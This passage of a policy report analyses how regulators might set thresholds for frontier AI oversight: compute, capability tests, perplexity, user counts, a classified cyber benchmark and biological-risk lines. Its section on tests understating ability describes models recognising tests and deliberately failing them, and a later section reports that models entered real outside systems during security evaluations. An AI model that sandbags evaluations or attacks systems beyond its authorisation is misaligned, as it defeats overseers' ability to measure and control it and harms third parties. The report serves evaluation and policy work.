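Computation used at the time of answering has a larger effect on the whole field. A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps before answering, and it can often solve harder problems if it has longer to work. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new laws relied on pretraining scale just as companies were turning to this approach. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, uses hypothetical figures to illustrate the trade-off. An ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take 10^24 in a model that works for longer.

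Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from later stages. A law that includes reinforcement learning in its compute total would capture part of that shift, but it would still miss the computation a model uses when it answers.

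### How drafters try to close the gaps

The most common solution is to count compute cumulatively, as FRONTIER and the AI Act do, so that splitting training into stages does not reset the total. The AI Act also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, which captures some of the compute used in distillation but not the compute used to train the stronger model. The version of the RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 dealt with distillation more directly, covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million.

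FRONTIER also covers changes made after training. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights. Giving a model new tools that make it much more capable could qualify, even without further training. But the provision applies only to models that are already above 10^26.

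No drafter has yet found a convincing way to extend a training threshold to cover the computation a model uses to answer questions. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training*, the AI Act, President Biden's 2023 order and the British approach all leave it out. The amount varies from one question to the next, and a weak model with many users could use far more in total than a dangerous model with a few. Testing a model with the tools and working time that its users will have is more practical.

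### Capability tests as the trigger

Company safety frameworks usually start by describing a dangerous ability. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI called a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. Companies then choose tests to indicate whether a model has reached that level, and specify the safeguards the model needs if it has. FRONTIER would require large developers to follow this pattern by identifying their own risk thresholds, assessing each frontier model against them, and using a third party to assess the risk that a model will exceed them.

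Turning the description into a score is the hard part. A developer might set the threshold at solving 60% of a set of difficult problems, but would rarely have a clear reason to choose 60% over 50% or 70%. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that test scores can rank models but cannot show how much more capable one is than another. A small rise in the score might represent a huge gain in ability, or almost none. The post adds that for some tasks, any success at all would be transformative.

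Capability tests also become less useful as models improve. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. A trigger at 85% would have singled out GPT-4 in 2023, but two years later it would have been almost useless to a regulator deciding which models needed attention.

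A regulator also cannot easily forecast capability test scores before training. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, which examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests, explains that pretraining performance improves predictably with scale, but performance on particular tasks does not. Officials can therefore learn from a compute estimate that a larger model is coming, but not what it will be able to do.

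#### Why tests understate ability

A model may score poorly because it lacks an ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. They may have used weak prompts, given the model too few tools or encountered refusals that a determined user would get around. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about an earlier Anthropic model, criticised the apparently shallow access given to the UK's AI Safety Institute. It warned that users with more time and better techniques might later find dangerous abilities that the evaluators had missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn down or switch off safety filters.

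Even skilled testers with full access can miss a rare success. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task once in every 1,000 attempts, on average. A test with 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of recording no successes, but a user who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Zero successes in 100 attempts is consistent with a true success rate as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A report should therefore include the number of attempts and the range of success rates consistent with the result.

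Test questions often look unlike real work, and a model that notices this may respond differently. It might behave unusually well, which makes its safeguards look more reliable than they are, or perform below its ability, which makes it look less capable than it is. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a set of dangerous tasks but recognises 70% of them as tests and deliberately fails those. It will solve 70% of the remaining 30% and score 21%.

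More attempts would not correct this error, because the model would fail the same way each time. Evaluators can make tests resemble ordinary use, check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized the test, or train a copy to perform the task as well as it can and see whether the score rises sharply. None of these checks is conclusive. A regulator should ask what the developer did to detect deliberate failure, and put less trust in a low score if the developer did nothing.

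#### How to set a safety margin

A safety margin places the trigger below the level that would be dangerous. Suppose experts conclude that a model would be dangerous if it could solve 60% of the problems on a test. Past experience suggests that better prompts and tools will add 15 percentage points after testing, and that updates will add another 10 before the next test. A model that scores 35% could therefore reach 60% before it is tested again, so the regulator should set the trigger at 35%.

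The trigger must also allow for chance. On a test of 100 problems, a model whose true score is 35% has about a one-in-twenty chance of scoring 27% or less. Setting the trigger at 27% would therefore catch most models with a true score of 35%. With 1,000 problems, the allowance shrinks from about 8 points to 2.5, so the regulator could set a higher trigger and cause fewer false alarms.

The numbers are invented, but the method shows developers and regulators where they disagree. A developer that wants a trigger of 50% has to explain why later improvements will add at most 10 points. The method would still miss the model that deliberately failed its tests, because that model scored 21%, below even the 27% trigger. Ten points may also represent more ability at one end of a scale than at the other, so a regulator should check the margin against past models. It should also retest when a developer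 makes a major change.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI has proposed a measure that lies between compute and a capability test. *Perplexity* describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token in the text, the evaluator records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With *N* tokens and probabilities *p*, the formula is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

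If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call *pretraining loss* when they measure it before the later stages of training.

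*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) argues for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also published the company's own figures, even though this gave competitors an advantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, 30 November 2026) calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

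According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the essay describes perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". It ties the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do, but it does not give a number, name anyone to check compliance or explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

For a regulator, perplexity has an advantage over compute because it stays the same if a better algorithm lets a developer train the same model with a sixth of the operations. Developers can also forecast pretraining loss fairly well, so a regulator could ask for the expected figure before a large run. Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers perplexity a natural metric to track and to use for limits.

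Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and praised OpenAI's openness, but identified three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技) reported the details in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Kaplan first objects that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on the overall capability measure that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, scoring 137 compared with 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3.

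Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make the reported loss look worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites another point from Anthropic's reply, that developers held at a pretraining limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

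Evidence from downloadable models supports the first objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. The reasoning models' capability still rose about 52% as fast as that of the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the result applied to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result applies so directly, especially since companies facing a cap would put more effort into everything it did not cover.

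Companies also divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their loss scores are hard to compare, as Mowshowitz points out. Calculating loss per byte instead of per token would remove the first difference. A regulator would also need a common set of test documents that no developer had trained on, and would have to keep it secret.

These objections weigh heavily against making perplexity the only limit, but less against asking developers to report it. A sharp improvement in perplexity would alert officials to a stronger base model even if it was trained with little compute. Kaplan wants to track loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A reporting rule could cover all four without agreement on where to set a limit.

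### Counting users

User numbers measure *reach*, the number of people or businesses that a model could affect. Bommasani and colleagues list them as an alternative to compute for deciding whom a government policy should cover. The AI Act includes reach among its criteria for designating a model, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

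Reach, the number of people who use a model, is a sensible measure for harms that grow with use. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to one in every million users would give it to about 500 people if it had 500 million users, but probably to no one if it had 10,000. Reach is less useful for catastrophic misuse, because one capable attacker can cause a catastrophe and might be among a model's only 50 users. User counts also come too late to trigger duties that should apply before release, and nobody can reliably count the users of a downloadable model once copies spread.

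The strongest models may have no outside users. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's December figures included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's most capable public model. A threshold based on the number of customers would have missed all three, even though someone could steal them or an employee could misuse them. Reach is therefore a better basis for adding duties to address consumer harm than for deciding which models need testing for catastrophic risk.

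### The two-stage rule

A two-stage rule screens models by training compute, then imposes heavier duties based on test results. Most of the literature that Ansari surveys in *Beyond Training* supports something close to this. FRONTIER already contains part of such a rule, since compute brings a model under the law and the developer then assesses whether the model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk.

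The practical argument for this arrangement is that it saves money. Suppose developers release 500 general-purpose models a year and thorough testing costs $2 million per model. Testing every model would cost $1 billion. Testing only 40 models selected by a compute screen would cost $80 million, and evaluators could spend more time on each. The screen also gives officials early notice, and a harmless model above the compute threshold undergoes a test instead of a full review.

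The main objection is that errors accumulate. If the screen selects 90% of dangerous models and the tests identify 80% of those, the rule catches 72%. If better algorithms reduced the share the screen selects to 50%, the rule would catch only 40%. Improving the tests could not raise the total above 50%, because half the dangerous models would never be tested.

Critics can also object that the second stage depends on the weakest science. Developers often run the tests themselves, and a company that expects a high score to delay its product has little reason to try hard to get one. A rule based on compute alone at least leaves less room for argument. Executive Order 14409 relies on its classified cyber test without a compute screen, but that works only if the government already knows which models to test.

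On balance, the two-stage rule is still the better choice, provided that the screen is low and regulators have a power like the Commission's to call in a smaller model when its test results, perplexity or use give them reason for concern. Given what Anthropic has disclosed about its 2026 models, the EU's 10^25 is a safer starting point than 10^26 for a duty to notify and test. FRONTIER's July text meets neither condition. Its screen begins at 10^26, and the official in charge of it may raise the number but not lower it.

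## Setting a threshold for cyber attacks and national security

Under Executive Order 14409, a model becomes a *covered frontier model* if a classified test shows that it is good enough at attacking computer systems. The order has no compute threshold. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so skilled at exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations.

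### What section 3 of the order requires

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) required the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) to develop "a classified benchmarking process" within 60 days. They had to consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Insurance Journal (2026) describes CAISI as the government's main hub for testing AI models. Its formal role in this process is only advisory, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects it to play a meaningful part.

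The director of the NSA makes the final decision after consulting other officials, but it is not quite clear what that decision covers. The sentence that names the director follows an instruction to "determine the threshold", so read literally, the decision is about where to set the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as also covering the verdict on each model.

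The departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, though press reports often describe them as coming before public release. If the government used the full 30 days and the partners then had the model for six weeks before its public release, the public would get it about ten weeks after the government did.

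An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and the president declined to sign it on 21 May. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group, some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but this does not stop them from using other powers. The government put export controls on two Anthropic models that same month. The voluntary design may reflect legal doubts. While the administration was still considering a review system, Lawfare found it unclear what authority would let a president force developers to take part.

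### Why the order measures cyber skill

The order does not explain why it uses cyber capability instead of compute, but the events that led to it suggest that officials were worried about that capability specifically. Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported in May that the administration was grappling with the security implications of models like Mythos. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, describes the order as a response to a new industry practice of limiting access to the strongest cyber models, as OpenAI does through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

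Training compute predicts a single skill even less reliably than it predicts general ability, because further training on security problems may add little to a model's total compute. A direct test of cyber skills would show the effect of that training.

The drawback is that the government needs a good test. Developers have already tried to write their own. Each member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting and evaluating the thresholds can be challenging.

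### What government tests have found

The NSA's results are secret, so most of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI uses two main kinds of test. In a *capture-the-flag* task, the model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. In a *cyber range*, the model must carry out a whole attack on a simulated network.

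AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. On a cyber range called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a corporate network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

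| Result published (2026) | Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| July, updated August | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
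| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The results for two versions of Mythos Preview show why testing a model once is not enough. The first version could not complete Cooling Tower, a cyber range that includes industrial control systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* attributes the second version's better results to a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the same model. If the government finds that a model is not covered, that finding should therefore apply only to the version it tested.

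Ten attempts are also too few to apply a precise threshold. A score of 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and 6 out of 10 with anything from 26% to 88%, so neither result would show whether a model was above or below a 50% threshold. It would make more sense to treat any complete takeover as crossing the threshold. A model with a 30% success rate has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and AISI estimates that a full-length attempt with some earlier Claude models costs roughly $85. Real attackers might get fewer chances, since a failed attempt could alert the victim.

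#### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

A threshold set at one complete takeover of The Last Ones range would have covered one model in April and at least five by mid-August. By then, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, according to a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), and so had Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

AISI also measures the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, judged by how long a human expert would need. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a developer whose best model could handle two-hour tasks would reach an eight-hour threshold in a little over nine months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, and came so close to perfect scores on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits well. It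 could calculate a figure only because it had capped how much text the models could process on each task. Any official threshold would have to state such a cap, because the same model can pass or fail depending on how much text it is allowed to process.

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is still strong evidence of a jump in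 ability. But the range can no longer be used to distinguish between the strongest models, so the next threshold will need a network with active defenders.

#### Why one test is not enough

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome is *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41, compared with an average of 20 for the most capable models. A threshold based on ExploitBench would have excluded Kimi K3, but one based on a single takeover of The Last Ones would have included it. Attackers need only one route, so a model should be covered if it meets either threshold.

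Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen public tests and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. These tests mostly measure how well a model exploits known flaws, and Epoch AI found much less evidence of a leap in finding new ones. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, received one report of a minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

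The NSA's benchmark ought to include code-breaking, because tests on a network range would not predict the damage it could do. Suppose a model found a mathematical weakness that halved the effective length of a 128-bit key, cutting the attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64. If nobody had adopted the encryption system yet, its designers could withdraw it and no one would be in danger. A similar attack on a widely used system could expose far more than the takeover of one company's network.

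### Whether more attacks have followed

Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November that AI was helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever. Major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received fixes for more than a thousand in a month.

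A surge in known flaws could lead to more attacks even if attackers exploited the same share of them. For example, if attackers exploit 1% of recorded flaws and the yearly total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number they exploit also doubles, from 500 to 1,000. But the number of exploited flaws does not show how many attacks are carried out or how much damage they do. According to Martin, when Horne spoke, experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries.

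Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, and that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap downloadable models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). A threshold for the newest frontier models would have done little to prevent those attacks. The case for such a threshold rests on what stronger models could do next. The NCSC takes that prospect seriously in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which appeared on the same day as the Zero Energy results.

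The tests themselves have also caused harm. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from several developers entered real outside systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. AISI had an incident of its own and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A rule that requires dangerous-capability tests should therefore also set security standards for them. The incidents also show that a model can do damage using modest skills if it misjudges what it is allowed to attack, and tests of skill do not measure that judgment.

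### Secret or published criteria

The White House said in August that it had finished the framework on time. It has kept the benchmarks and threshold classified, though The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only companies that may take part will learn the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country cannot regulate such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

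Keeping the test secret makes review harder to evade. A developer that knew the tasks could avoid review by training its model to fail them while leaving its other hacking skills intact. With a secret test, it would have to weaken the model broadly, which would also make the model worse at ordinary programming. Publishing the tasks could also reveal to hostile governments which kinds of attack the NSA fears most.

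The burden falls mainly on developers, who cannot predict whether a model will be covered when they plan its training. They can ask, but the order promises to share assessments only "as appropriate". Davis Wright Tremaine points out that officials could widen or narrow the review without telling the public. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), argues that the label itself isn't voluntary, because the NSA applies it through a benchmark that developers can neither see nor contest. That is true of models already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer, but it would normally need the developer's help to test an unreleased model. The agency would like that help from every developer, but in Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), its deputy director does not say which companies are taking part.

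Nobody outside the government can check the NSA's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites reports that CAISI was ordered to stop publishing its test results, which would remove another check. CAISI published the assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so any such order cannot have covered all test results.

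#### A public screen with a classified test behind it

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a compromise based on export controls. For decades, the American government published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds at which its rules applied, but kept its assessment methods secret. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how officials would examine their products. For AI, De Mooy would have the government publish a screen based on compute or capability, the kinds of ability that lead to designation, and the standard of evidence, but keep the detailed attack tests classified.

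If the government screened models only with a public cyber test, developers could train their models to fail it. One solution is to test any model that meets either of two measures, for example using more than 10^25 training operations or completing a published cyber range once in ten attempts. A large model that failed the range on purpose would still exceed the compute threshold, and the classified stage would then test it on networks that the developer had never seen. A small model trained to fail the public range could still avoid review, so officials would also need a power like the European Commission's to call in smaller models.

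This arrangement would solve most of the notice problem with little harm to security, and it is better than keeping everything secret. It would not catch errors in the classified stage. To catch those, the Federation of American Scientists suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, which matters when the whole review can last no more than 30 days.

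Neither change would apply to a foreign developer that stays out of the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models once they are released. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI found a similar gap for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June whose cyber skills matched those of a closed model from February. If the gap holds, a threshold for closed models gives defenders a few months to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

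### The same skill repairs and attacks

Whether those months are useful depends on who has the model. Defenders need to find flaws to fix them, and attackers need to find them to exploit them, so holding back a model that can find flaws delays repairs as well as attacks. Palo Alto Networks, which had early access to Mythos Preview as a partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, claimed that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. According to Epoch AI, the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, although much of that increase may reflect a surge in spending.

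Suppose a bank using a new AI model needs 30 days to find and fix a flaw in its software, and a criminal using the same model needs 2 days to find and exploit it. If both get the model on the same day, the bank is exposed for 28 days. If the bank gets the model 30 days before the criminal, it will have fixed the flaw by the time the criminal starts. But if the government delays the release for everyone by 30 days, the bank is still exposed for 28 days, starting a month later.

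Early access for trusted partners therefore provides most of the protection, and it begins only after the government's 30-day review. Unless the government uses that time to find and report flaws itself, a longer review only postpones the repairs. The choice of partners matters as much. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as candidates for access to covered models, but De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had access in August and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. A small software company left off the list would gain nothing from the delay unless a partner happened to find the flaws in its software.

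Another way to protect defenders is to base the threshold on a model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks or take over networks, rather than its ability to find flaws. Attack skills are more useful to criminals, while defenders most need help finding flaws, which earlier models already did well. This threshold would not cover ordinary bug-hunting tools. The separation isn't perfect, because building an attack is also the best way to prove that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised so few false alarms. Defenders would still want the complete model, which is a reason to combine the threshold with early access instead of a ban.

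Early access may not keep defenders ahead. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that they cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. For instance, a hospital has to make sure an automated repair will not shut down its systems, while a criminal doesn't care. RUSI, a British defence think tank, is less sure that attackers will benefit. If both sides have comparable tools, it expects the advantage to shift to what people can still add, such as niche skills or insiders.

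### Chemical, nuclear and military uses

A model that was excellent at chemistry but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, however dangerous it was. CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers are broader and cover chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

Chemical risks are harder to test than cyber attacks. A model can attack a simulated network from start to finish and a computer can score the result, but evaluators can't let a model make nerve gas, so they have to use harmless substitutes or ask experts to grade written plans. They also need to know whether the advice would help someone who already had some training. For nuclear weapons, much of the knowledge needed to write and grade the questions is classified, so only cleared government staff could run a full test. Uranium and plutonium are also difficult to obtain, which limits what good advice can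 achieve, and the threshold should take that into account.

Military uses raise a separate problem, because helping to choose targets may be what the buyer wants. A test would have to measure how often the model misidentifies a target and whether the officers using it notice. Both results depend on the weapon and the people involved as much as on the model, so each military system needs its own test before its first use and again after any major change.

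## Setting a threshold for biological risk and public health

AI could contribute to a biological attack in two ways. A general-purpose model could coach a novice through laboratory work that people normally learn from a teacher. A specialised model, trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, could help an expert design something new. The strongest general-purpose models come from a few rich companies, while a university can afford to train a specialised one, so no single compute threshold suits both.

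### The separate line at 10^23 operations

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any model trained on "primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. They had to provide the same information as other developers covered by the order. Until the government issued testing guidance, that included the results of any tests of whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to obtain biological weapons.

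The order does not explain the number, but it is fairly clear why the threshold is lower. A small model can be very useful to a specialist when all of its training goes into one subject. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each link in a chain of molecules. A model can learn the patterns in those strings, much as a language model learns the patterns in sentences, and then predict a protein's shape or propose a new protein. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people could use such tools to design new pathogens or toxins, or to alter a dangerous sequence so that it no longer matches a list of prohibited ones.

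Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* covered nearly a hundred models in early 2024 and found only one above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B. This protein model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which works out to 6 × 10^23 operations. Tsinghua University and a Chinese biotech company developed it, so an American reporting order probably could not have applied to them. But more than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, and training compute in the field was growing eight- to tenfold a year. At that rate, many university groups would have crossed the threshold with their next model.

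The biology threshold ended when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Later laws in California, New York and Illinois kept only the general threshold, and testing under Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber skills.

### A sequence model that every general threshold misses

Suppose a small company trains a protein model with 5 × 10^23 operations. That is five times the old biology threshold, but a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a two-hundredth of the American one. If the company increased its compute ninefold every year, it would take about 16 months to reach the EU's threshold and nearly two and a half years to reach the American one.

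Even then, the model might not be covered. The July text of the FRONTIER Act applies only to foundation models, and a model that reads and writes only proteins is arguably too specialised to be one. The EU's duties, and the Commission's power to designate smaller models, also apply only to general-purpose models. A law therefore has to name biological models separately, because lowering the general threshold would not change which types of model are covered.

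Restoring the old wording would leave another gap because of the word "primarily". Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica-120B, a language model that used more than 10^23 operations and whose training data included protein and DNA databases. Biological data made up a minority of its training data, so the order probably did not cover the model. The company in the earlier example could avoid the requirement in the same way. If it spent another 6 × 10^23 operations training its model on ordinary text, biology would account for only 45% of the total, even though the model would have been trained on just as many proteins.

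A better rule would count only the operations spent on biological sequences. The usual formula still works if the number of biological tokens replaces the total number of tokens. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical general model trained with 10^25 operations on about ten trillion tokens, which could include all of the roughly seven billion protein sequences in public databases. Assuming 200 tokens per sequence, the proteins would make up 14% of the data and account for 1.4 × 10^24 operations. This model, which the old rule would have exempted, would be at fourteen times the threshold under the revised rule.

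This count is still only a screen. A model of plant enzymes would cross the threshold as easily as a model of viruses, so crossing it should lead to a short report and some questions about the model's purpose.

### What happened when novices had help

For general-purpose models, the main question is how much they help someone who could not otherwise do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions, and 76 to use only the internet.

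The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with no teaching beyond safety and a short introduction to AI. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was whether they completed the middle three, which together represent the core steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

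| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio or significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Grew cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | Ratio 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

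Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main result is very uncertain. It is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. The estimate of 1.42 uses more of the data, but Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing the results. That analysis gives an 86% probability that AI helped at least a little. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, which suggests the models helped people get started and keep going. But both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one.

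The trial was too small for a task this hard. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial with a good chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need roughly 250 people in each group.

The result does not prove that current models are safe. The participants used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. Those models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues say newer biology tools have reduced this weakness. However, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike an attacker, did not have to obtain their own materials.

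The trial also shows the danger of basing a trigger on written tests alone. When the trial took place, leading models were already beating experts on written biology benchmarks. A rule imposing heavy duties on any model that matched an expert's score would have covered all of them, without evidence that they helped novices much in the lab.

But laboratory trials are too slow to use before every release. This one took eight weeks to run and another six months to publish, far longer than the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409. A government could instead fund one large trial a year and check which cheaper tests predict its results.

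### Where Anthropic draws its own lines

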